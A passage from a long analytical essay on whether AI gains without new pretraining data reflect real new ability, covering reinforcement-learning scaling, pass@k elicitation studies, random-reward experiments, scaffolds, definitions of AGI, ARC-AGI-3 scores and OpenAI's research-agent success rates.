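$$R_C = R_0 + (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $R_C$ is the success rate after using compute $C$, $R_0$ is the rate at the start, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute that achieves half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. With $B = 1$, ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$ achieves 91% of the possible gain and 100 times achieves 99%. For a model with 8 billion weights, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours correctly predicted the result at 100,000.

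This supports Ord on one point, because returns run out for a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. But doing the model's final calculations at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and a larger model also had a higher ceiling. The experiments made repeated passes over the same 53,000 mathematics problems, whereas a commercial developer would keep adding harder ones. A slope from the charts for o1 therefore can't show where reinforcement learning stops being worthwhile. It does suggest that developers will have to keep buying better base models and new tasks, which is the opposite of what premise 5 requires.

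### More reinforcement learning on the same base model

Vladimir Nesov, who writes online about how companies train their models, thinks that OpenAI's releases alternate between these two sources of progress. In his account, OpenAI first releases a new base model with only enough reinforcement learning to beat its predecessor. Later releases add more reinforcement learning to that base model, until they are nearly as good as the first release on the next base model. GPT-5.2 would be an early release and GPT-5.4 a late one, followed by GPT-5.5 on a larger base model.

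This is an inference from prices, cutoffs and performance, and OpenAI has not confirmed it. The price per token doubled from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, which fits a larger model but could have other causes. Nesov also predicted that GPT-5.6 would be GPT-5.5's base model with more reinforcement learning. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated cutoff is two months later than GPT-5.5's, but this doesn't settle whether they share a base model, because mid-training can move a cutoff. Some readers doubted that OpenAI was deliberately smoothing out its progress. A company that wants to release a better model as often as possible might produce the same pattern.

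If Nesov is right, gains at an unchanged cutoff would come from OpenAI getting more out of the same base model, and would shrink as OpenAI approached that model's ceiling. The next large gain would then need a new base model, which usually also has a later cutoff. Anyone who extrapolated from the gains between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 would be assuming that reinforcement learning could keep improving the same base model at the same rate.

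### Training in one skill after another

The amount of new data in post-training may also be evidence of how far away human-level intelligence is. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host (not the Patel at SemiAnalysis), argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) that it suggests a longer wait. Companies are paying to teach models to use web browsers, spreadsheets and other software one after another. Patel says this would be pointless if models were about to learn such skills on the job. If they aren't, he argues, artificial general intelligence, which he defines roughly as the ability to automate 95% of knowledge work completely, isn't imminent.

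Patel's main example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel replies that her work is full of such small judgements, many of them specific to one laboratory, and nobody will build a separate training programme for each. A new employee learns them from experience and a few corrections.

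One reply is that it's more efficient to teach a skill once than to have every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools but thinks most jobs depend heavily on knowledge of a particular company. Another reply is that reinforcement learning only has to produce an automated AI researcher, which could then work out how to build a better learner. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people have worked on for most of a century. He adds that a company with this plan wouldn't need to teach its models to make slides.

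That last point is weak, because companies also need revenue. A model that makes good slides can earn money for a year or two even if a much better learner is on the way. The purchases are good evidence that today's models don't learn as people do, but much weaker evidence about how long that will last.

A reader of Patel's essay raised a more fundamental objection, that training on enough varied tasks might give models a general ability to act, just as pretraining on enough varied text gave them a general understanding of the world. Such a model could enter an unfamiliar workplace, take notes and work out what to do. Even if it needed 1,000 times as much experience as a person, tens of thousands of copies could gather that experience at once. The reader conceded that this wouldn't work for something like winning a war, which nobody can practise 1,000 times.

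Whether this happens depends on how well skills transfer from one task to another, and the evidence is mixed. Training on Absolute Zero's programming tasks raised mathematics scores by 15 points, but programming models trained on human-chosen problems gained an average of only 0.65 points. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks don't transfer especially well to other abilities. Ord expects reinforcement learning to produce deep but narrow skills, partly because each attempt contains so little information. He points out that DeepMind once had a system that was superhuman at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses against a child. That system wasn't pretrained on language, though, so it may be a poor guide to models that were.

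Patel supported his argument with a passage by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who saw the billions of dollars that companies spend on expert examples as a sign that their models lack the core of human learning, and had moved slightly towards longer timelines because of it. In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), recorded nine months after the essay, Millidge says that reinforcement learning already generalises in practice. He now thinks models are unlikely to excel at everything people put into a training environment but disappoint outside it, though he can still imagine this happening. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, is more cautious. He says that each new model amazes people but starts to feel dumb after about a month, because its weakest abilities limit what it can do, and that it is hard to predict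 how many more times this will happen.

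## Whether post-training adds ability or draws out what was there

Post-training can improve a model through new tasks and text, but it can also draw out ability the base model already has. The base model may solve a problem on only one attempt in fifty, or only with a helpful prompt, and post-training may just make it succeed more often.

If elicitation explains most gains at an unchanged cutoff, premise 4 fails for another reason. In that case, the ability came from pretraining on the old text, and the newer release only made it visible. Morris and colleagues got a large gain from adjusting only 13 numbers, which suggests this sometimes happens. Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about how often.

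### Counting attempts

One way to separate elicited ability from new ability is to give a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model is right 2% of the time, so its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is $1-0.98^{256}$, or about 99.4%. If training raises the success rate to 60%, pass@1 becomes 30 times higher, which looks like a large gain on an ordinary benchmark, but pass@256 can rise by only 0.6 points. If the base model's success rate had been zero, both figures would have risen a lot. A rise in pass@1 alone therefore points to elicitation, while a rise in both suggests that training added ability.

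Researchers don't know $p$, so they make $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ would include a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

For example, if two of eight attempts are correct, pass@2 is $1-15/28$, or 46%. The score on a whole test is the average over its problems.

A model that fails every attempt at a problem may still be able to solve it. If its success rate is 1%, it has about a 1 in 13 chance of failing 256 attempts in a row. But a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text, so with enough attempts it would write almost any proof by chance. Whether a base model counts as able to solve a problem therefore depends on how many attempts the researchers allow.

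### Base models that catch up

The best-known use of this method is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared base models with versions trained with RLVR. The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and Llama 3.1 8B, on six tests ranging from GSM8K to the 2024 AIME. The models had up to 1,024 attempts at each AIME problem and up to 128 at each problem on most of the other tests.

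The trained models were clearly better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On a test called Minerva, the 32-billion-weight base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The pattern was similar for programming and for mathematics problems with pictures, though the starting models in those experiments had already had some post-training.

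Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level math problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first-attempt score nearly tripled, while the share of problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts fell by 5 points. A likely reason is that training makes the model use often-rewarded methods more and rarer ones less, and some problems can be solved only by a rare method. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

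The evidence that RLVR narrows a model's range is weaker than the evidence that it adds little. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, and on MATH500, an easier test, the models trained with each had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). Three of the six were also slightly ahead on the olympiad-level test. The clear losses came with longer training on the same 2,000 problems.

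The results also don't show that post-training in general is limited in this way. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its base model no matter how many attempts each was given. Those solutions were new data, and they introduced methods that the smaller model rarely found by itself.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for the same difference inside the models. They traced which attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, were active during reasoning. Fine-tuning on worked solutions activated many new heads. Reinforcement learning activated few, and it kept or dropped them as the reward rose and fell. This is weak support for the idea that reinforcement learning mostly adjusts what is already there. The reinforcement learning experiments used very small models. Also, when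 the researchers switched off newly active heads in a larger model trained on a teacher model's solutions, its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 40% to 53%, so those heads can't have been essential to its reasoning.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

A base model may also get some correct answers by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. To exclude such cases, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K. It counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written reasoning (the "chain of thought") are correct.

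They compared one base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with a version of it trained by RLVR, and had a smaller model judge every solution several times. On ordinary pass@K, the base model caught up, as in the earlier study. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed well ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME even at 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because that contest took place after the base model's training data ended. The difference was small on two easier tests, and there was none on Minerva, which has many physics problems, whereas the training had used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

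Guessing probably explains part of the base models' catch-up on the AIME, but not the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues checked some solutions by hand. Among the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one sound solution, as did five of the six clear cases on the AIME. The trend was similar after they removed 12 AIME problems whose answers a model could easily guess. The base models also caught up on programming problems, where a program has to pass a set of tests and is very hard to get right by luck.

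Wen and colleagues also explain how a checker that looks only at answers can improve the reasoning behind them. Suppose that a quarter of a model's attempts are soundly reasoned, and that 90% of the sound attempts and 10% of the unsound ones end in the right answer. The average reward is then 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.46. Applying the usual formula for the advantage gives

$$\frac{0.9-0.3}{0.46}\approx +1.3 \quad\text{for sound attempts,}\qquad \frac{0.1-0.3}{0.46}\approx -0.4 \quad\text{for unsound ones}$$

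on average, so training makes sound reasoning more likely. But this works only if some of the model's attempts are already sound. It is an account of how RLVR makes a model reason well more often, and someone who thinks that RLVR only elicits could accept all of it.

### Problems the base model never solves

RLVR has difficulty going further because it can't learn from a problem on which every attempt fails. If a model makes $G$ attempts with success rate $p$, the chance of getting both correct and incorrect attempts to compare is

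$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

If a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts is 7.7% when $p$ is 1%, but only 0.08% when $p$ is 0.01%. Training will therefore mostly improve what the model already does occasionally. It could still extend the model's abilities in stages if practice on the 1% problems also made the model better at the 0.01% problems. That would take a lot of training on varied problems.

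Two studies that Wen and colleagues discuss fit this possibility. ProRL trained for longer than usual and found new patterns of reasoning, but also some loss in pass@K. It suggests that earlier experiments may have stopped too soon and stayed within one field. AceReason-Nemotron improved pass@K at up to 1,024 attempts, with a lasting lead on recent programming problems.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (June 2026) combined RLVR with a small amount of fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions. In each of three training rounds, the model first attempted every practice problem 256 times. The researchers picked 20 to 43 problems that it had solved rarely or never, fine-tuned it on the teacher's full solutions to them, and then ran ordinary RLVR on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models, average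 pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Summed across the models, the base versions had failed 538 test problems. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that the base versions had solved.

These gains are probably too large to be due to chance, but they don't show that reinforcement learning alone can go beyond the base model, because a teacher supplied the missing solutions. The base scores are also suspiciously low. Wen and colleagues trusted one of the five models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to judge other models' reasoning, yet here it got only 15% of MATH500 right on the first attempt and none of the 2024 AIME. Perhaps a limit on answer length or an unsuitable prompt held it back. If so, the base models could already solve some of the 226 problems. The main table also lists 63.9% as Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH500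 for one attempt, but the full results list it as the score for two.

The three main studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Yue and colleagues counted right answers after fairly short training with no outside help. Wen and colleagues changed what counts as a success, and Cai and colleagues added a teacher. One can consistently believe that plain RLVR on a small set of problems mostly draws out existing ability, that it improves reasoning as well as answers, and that new solutions or long, varied training can take a model further.

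None of these experiments can settle whether post-training added ability to OpenAI's models or drew out what was there. The largest model tested has 32 billion weights, and the training used far less compute than o3's. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison for GPT-5 because they don't have access to its base model.

### Gains from random rewards

Post-training can raise a model's scores even when the rewards have nothing to do with the right answer, which suggests that it draws out ability the model already had. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned any mathematics from it. Llama and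 OLMo2 models gained little from the same training or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the Qwen model's pretraining data included the test problems. They gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem to continue. It reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems and, from the partial text alone, answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On newer tests, the Qwen model reproduced fewer problems, 20% for the 2024 AIME and none for the 2025 AIME.

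The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that the model couldn't have memorised. On these, rewarding correct answers produced steady improvement, random rewards produced no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They also found that some of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the format of the questions. The base model did much worse when questions came in the standard chat format, and training largely restored the score it had without that format.

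On this account, the 21-point gain came mostly from the model getting better at retrieving old answers and handling the format. Wu and colleagues also rejected the rival explanation, that a model with strong mathematical ability can improve even under random rewards. That now looks premature, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also used newly generated arithmetic problems, and random rewards produced large gains in some of their runs.

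The experiments mainly used OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose developers published copies from many points in its training. Even correct rewards hardly helped copies from early in pretraining. Correct rewards worked on later copies, but random ones did little. With copies from after mid-training had begun, some runs with random rewards also improved greatly.

One of their experiments compared a copy from the end of pretraining with a copy that had gone through another 5 billion tokens of mid-training, about 0.1% of its training so far. Both trained on the same attempts with the same random rewards. On attempts written by the earlier copy, the earlier copy gained an average of 0.6 points and the later one gained 4.5. On attempts written by the later copy, they gained 2.9 and 13.7. In the best of the 16 runs, the later copy rose from 13.5% to 80%.

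The averages are a better guide than that best run, because identifying it required the answers, which the random rewards were meant to withhold. Still, the experiment shows that a training signal's effect depends heavily on the model receiving it. The prompt matters too. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, a copy of the model that began at 20.5% reached as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never got above 23%.

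Researchers still disagree about how random rewards produce these gains. Shao and colleagues suggested that clipping, a rule that limits the size of each update, favours what the model already tends to do, which for Qwen is to reason in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) compares the effect to training a model to be more confident, since random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied its answers are. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open. Contamination explains much of the original result on MATH-500, but it can't explain gains on newly created problems.

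Mid-training matters for premise 4 because its text is selected and often aimed at particular tasks. In another comparison by Mao and colleagues, two copies of OLMo-2 each scored 3.5% before reinforcement learning. With correct rewards, one reached 8.5% at best and the other 55%. A developer could therefore add text in mid-training that barely changes a model's score, and see the benefit only after reinforcement learning. The jump would look like pure elicitation even though the added text had made it possible.

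### Gains without changing the weights

Some elicitation methods need no training. A developer can write a better prompt, let the model reason for longer, or add a scaffold, which is a program built around the model that can divide a task into parts, store notes and send the model's errors back to it.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares post-training methods by estimating each one's compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much training compute would have brought the same improvement. For instance, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3's training had taken about 20 times as much compute, so the gain was more than 20.

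Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20.

| Technique | Trains the model? | Compute-equivalent gain | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | No | Over 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | 5 to 50 times as much |
| Step-by-step reasoning | No | Over 9 on many tests | 10 times |
| An agent scaffold | No | Over 10 on HumanEval | About 80 times |
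| Picking the best of 100 solutions | Only a separate verifier | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times |
| Calculator, search and other tools | Yes, briefly | Over 20 on several tests | No increase |

The estimates are rough, because Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's published results and could often give only a lower limit. A large gain may also be very narrow. The method behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, produced a gain of over 3,900 at following instructions but none on many other language tests. So a gain of 20 on one test doesn't make a model as useful as one trained with 20 times the compute.

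The figures describe models from 2023 and earlier. Developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools, so current models already include some of these gains, and adding the same prompt won't produce them again. Epoch AI later estimated that reasoning methods matched earlier performance with a tenth of the pretraining, which is a compute-equivalent gain of about 10.

Scaffolds still make a large difference to the newest models. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. On 3 September 2026 it published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, each obtained with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's features for managing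 context, the text and other input a model can draw on at any moment.

The 37-point difference is not evidence about Astra's training, because the model was the same both times. The foundation regards 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, so it is the right one for comparing Astra with other models. The 99.9% score is closer to what a customer with OpenAI's software could get. Comparing that score with an older model's score on the standard harness would credit the model with gains that came from the software.

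### Whether elicited ability counts as progress

A gain that is "only elicitation" can still be progress, though some people conclude from this evidence that it is none. If someone needs a correct proof but can't check the attempts, only the trained model is of any use, because the base model in the example above is right just once in 50 attempts. If they can check each attempt, the base model needs 50 on average and the trained model fewer than two, which makes the work about 30 times cheaper at the same price per attempt.

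Greater reliability can produce what looks like a new ability. Suppose a task has 20 steps that must all be right, and a model gets each step right half the time, independently of the others. It completes the task about once in a million attempts, so even its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is only 0.02%. If training raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model completes the task 36% of the time. Training has only elicited steps the model could often do already, but the model can now complete a task that was out of reach. The evidence that RLVR mostly elicits existing ability comes from short problems, and its effect on long tasks could be much larger.

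Elicitation can only draw out abilities the base model already has, and this limit matters for premise 5. In the experiments by Yue and colleagues, a model trained for 450 steps solved 28% of the olympiad-level problems on the first attempt, while its base model could solve 69% within 256 attempts, so first-attempt scores could more than double without any new ability. On MATH500 the figures were 76% and 96%, which leaves less room for improvement through elicitation. As the first figure approaches the second, further progress depends on new ability.

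If GPT-4o's base model could already solve many of the problems that made o1 famous, part of the progress people saw between the two releases had happened earlier, during pretraining. In that case, the older model's scores understated its ability, and ability grew more slowly than scores did.

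## Whether higher scores mean approaching human-level intelligence

Even if a gain at an unchanged training cutoff reflects real ability, the model may still be far from human level. How far depends on what "human-level" means, and famous milestones can be poor guides. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) cites the popular version of the Turing test, in which a computer must pass for a person in conversation. People had talked about that goal for decades, but daily life went on much as before when AI reached it.

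### Three definitions

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that does better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A model therefore qualifies only if it meets that standard even in its weakest occupations, and a higher average score is little evidence that it has improved in those. GPT-4, for example, did far better than GPT-3.5 on the bar exam but got the same 2 out of 5 in AP English Literature. Exams also test only a small part of what a job involves.

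*Levels of AGI* (2023), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, rates how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it can do. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better, a "competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult, and higher levels begin at the 90th and 99th percentiles. The paper rated ChatGPT as emerging AGI and AlphaZero as superhuman but narrow. This scheme is more favorable to the argument because it counts partial progress. But a higher mathematics score may only move a model up the narrow scale, and the levels don't show how much work it takes to get from one to the next.

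François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI tests, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is the wrong thing to measure. With enough practice or built-in knowledge, a developer can get almost any level of skill at a single task. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His full formula averages over many tasks and ways of training, but the core of it is

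$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

Priors are what the system has before it starts learning that helps with the task, and experience is the information it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how much the situations it must handle differ from those it has practised.

If two models train on the same text and the newer one is more skilled, its training process got more skill out of the same experience. That does not necessarily make the newer model more intelligent by this definition, because Chollet distinguishes between a system that learns and the program that results, and in pretraining the finished model is only the result. Stronger weight decay or extra passes over the text, for example, can make training more efficient without making the model itself a more efficient learner.

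Suppose the older model scores 40% on a test and the newer one scores 80%. Researchers then give both a game unlike anything in their training. If both models need 500 moves to learn to win, the newer one is more skilled at the test but no better at learning this game. If the newer model needs only 50 moves and the older one still needs 500, the newer one has learned with a tenth of the experience. On Chollet's definition, an improvement without new data is evidence of greater intelligence only in the second case.

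### What the ARC-AGI tests measure

Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI test to require few priors and little experience. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test taker has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Each has its own rule, so memorised answers to other puzzles should help little.

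GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early version of o1, are useful to compare because o1 has the same stated cutoff as GPT-4o. *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* reports that GPT-4o scored 9% on the public puzzles and o1-preview scored 21.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also reached 21% without o1's long reasoning, so o1-preview's higher score isn't strong evidence for the new training method.

The essay gives more weight to Blocksworld, a test in which a model has to plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks. The best earlier model solved 57.6% of the problems, and o1-preview solved 97.8%. Researchers also disguised the problems by replacing the usual words with unrelated ones. Earlier models then solved at most 4.3%, but o1-preview solved 52.8%. Memorised plans for stacking blocks would be little help with the disguised version, so o1-preview must have been doing some reasoning that carried over.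 Familiar wording still helped it a great deal, since its score fell by 45 points without it. o1-preview also used much more inference compute than the earlier models.

Scores on the first test have since reached 98%, leaving almost no room to measure further progress. ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's interactive test from March 2026, is closer to Chollet's definition. Its small games come with no instructions, so a player has to work out even the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with the number people take, so winning by trying everything earns little credit.

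People can solve every game in the test. When the test was released, the best AI score was about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, and it scored far higher with OpenAI's software. The foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

This is the best evidence so far that newer models can learn an unfamiliar task from less experience. But the test counts only the actions a model takes in the games, not its earlier practice. A developer could train a model on thousands of invented games, which would give it much more relevant knowledge than a person who had never played one. Outsiders don't know how much of this OpenAI did. Even if OpenAI did none, the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% would show improvement in only one kind of learning, in small games that are quick to play and give clear feedback.

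### How much data people and models need

People learn language from far less text than models do. A child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of about 13, according to the organisers of BabyLM, a contest to train models on similarly small amounts of text. Pretraining for a large model may use 30 trillion tokens, roughly 300,000 times as much. The researchers who trained models on 100 million or 200 million tokens found ways for them to learn much more from each token, but nobody has produced a model with a teenager's command of language from so little text.

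Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks on which today's models are based, often points out that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He has also made a calculation that reduces the apparent difference. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry perhaps 2 million bytes a second, which makes

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

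Thirty trillion tokens at three bytes each come to $0.9 \times 10^{14}$ bytes, nearly the same amount. LeCun concludes that text is too poor a source for human-level intelligence. Someone more optimistic about language models could instead conclude that people also need a lot of data, and that comparing word counts leaves most of it out.

Neither conclusion is secure. Much of what reaches the eyes is repetitive, and people who are blind from birth develop normal intelligence with a small fraction of that data. Evolution also gave people a head start, which some researchers compare to pretraining. But the human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can store at most 750 million bytes, and a model with a trillion weights is more than a thousand times larger. Evolution therefore can't have stored a large body of facts in the genome. It may have given people a very good way of learning, which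 Chollet's definition counts as intelligence.

An adult starting a new job also brings decades of experience, so it is fairer to compare them with a trained model. A trained model can learn a new rule from a few examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. It may learn faster than a person when a task can be explained in a page or two.

A model that had never encountered chess could learn the rules from a short text and play legal moves. A person could become a strong player over several thousand games, but there is no good evidence that a model could build up such a difficult skill within a single session. It would need further training, with many more games than the person needs. The model also loses what it has learned when the session ends, unless the software saves notes for it. Notes work well for facts and instructions but less well for skills that are hard to put into words.

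Better software can remove some of these limits. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 did better on ARC-AGI-3 when two settings let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long records of its work. Part of its apparent difficulty in learning during use therefore came from a lack of memory, which a developer could provide.

### AI research as a test of real work

OpenAI's records of its staff's work show how well AI's test performance carries over to a job. In September 2026, the company said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Staff still rarely used AI for high-level planning.

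OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often its coding agents finish research tasks without human help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Success rates varied even more with the kind of task. In October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. According to the article, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix.

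The 25% matters more than the 79% under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, because a researcher has to be able to do the whole job. The figures cover only tasks that staff chose to give to agents. Researchers probably keep much of the work they expect agents to fail at, so agents might do worse on a random sample of all the researchers' work.

The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives further details from OpenAI's update. Agents succeeded in only 29% of attempts to build environments for training and testing models. Post-training and safety researchers said people had come up with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, although models had helped carry them out. Some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas jointly with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. One of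 them still trusted their own judgement about which ideas were worth pursuing, but wasn't at all confident that this advantage would last.

### Naam's case against the benchmark charts

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that records like these show that benchmark trends are badly misleading. His main target is the time horizon, which measures how long a skilled human would need for the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate. In early 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of about four hours at 80% success. Others have extended the trend to newer models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the rule of thumb that the horizon doubles for every five points gained on the index.

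Naam then estimated the same quantity from company records. At 80% success, he found a horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. The horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's, and he says the difference is growing.

Part of the reason is that benchmark designers need tasks that a computer can mark. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. All the tasks can be scored automatically, none involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that in real workplaces, goals can change during a project and people may disagree about whether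 the result is any good.

A preliminary METR study of a more open-ended research problem, speeding up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT, also found modest results. METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour. After spending more than $10,000 on AI agents, it put their "expenditure horizon", a measure of how far spending on agents can replace human research effort, at between $0 and $3,000. The runs were from July, before Astra's release.

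Some people have used Naam's figures to argue more generally against forecasts of short AI timelines. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania cites Naam's chart in reply to a critic who had extrapolated from METR's results and the Epoch index. Hanania thinks market indicators are a better guide to AI's importance than claims from people in the industry.

A 33-fold difference is only about five doublings, so it wouldn't matter for long if real-world ability grew as fast as benchmark scores. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth soon makes up such differences. His case therefore depends on his second claim, that real-world horizons are also growing much more slowly.

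OpenAI's figures give that claim mixed support. METR calculates horizons by fitting an S-shaped curve to success rates at different task lengths. The rough results below come from fitting the same kind of curve to the two success rates OpenAI published for each month, using about 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
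| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | 50 minutes | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon hardly moved, so the same records can support either side, depending on how reliable a model has to be. The 80% horizon is very uncertain. If the success rate on the longer tasks in October had been 33% instead of 35%, the estimate would have been 24 minutes instead of 16. But slow growth at 80% is plausible if agents fail at some kinds of work regardless of task length. Even short tasks would then include many failures, and agents would reach 80% success only once they improved at those kinds of work.

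Naam's comparison has other problems. Benchmark times come from generally skilled programmers, and METR has estimated that an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times as fast. OpenAI's tasks are mostly in its researchers' own fields, so a task that takes them an hour might count as a ten-hour task on METR's scale, which could reduce the factor of 33 to about 3. OpenAI also warns that staff may give agents different work as the models improve. If they moved on to harder tasks, the success rates would understate the improvement.

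An agent can also be valuable without finishing long tasks alone. When OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. METR thinks AI help probably accounts for most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic, though Naam cites economists who attribute much of it to higher spending. These findings are compatible with a short 80% horizon. An agent that fails half the time may still help a researcher who can check its work quickly, but a company couldn't rely on it to replace that researcher.

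### Whether present methods can reach human level

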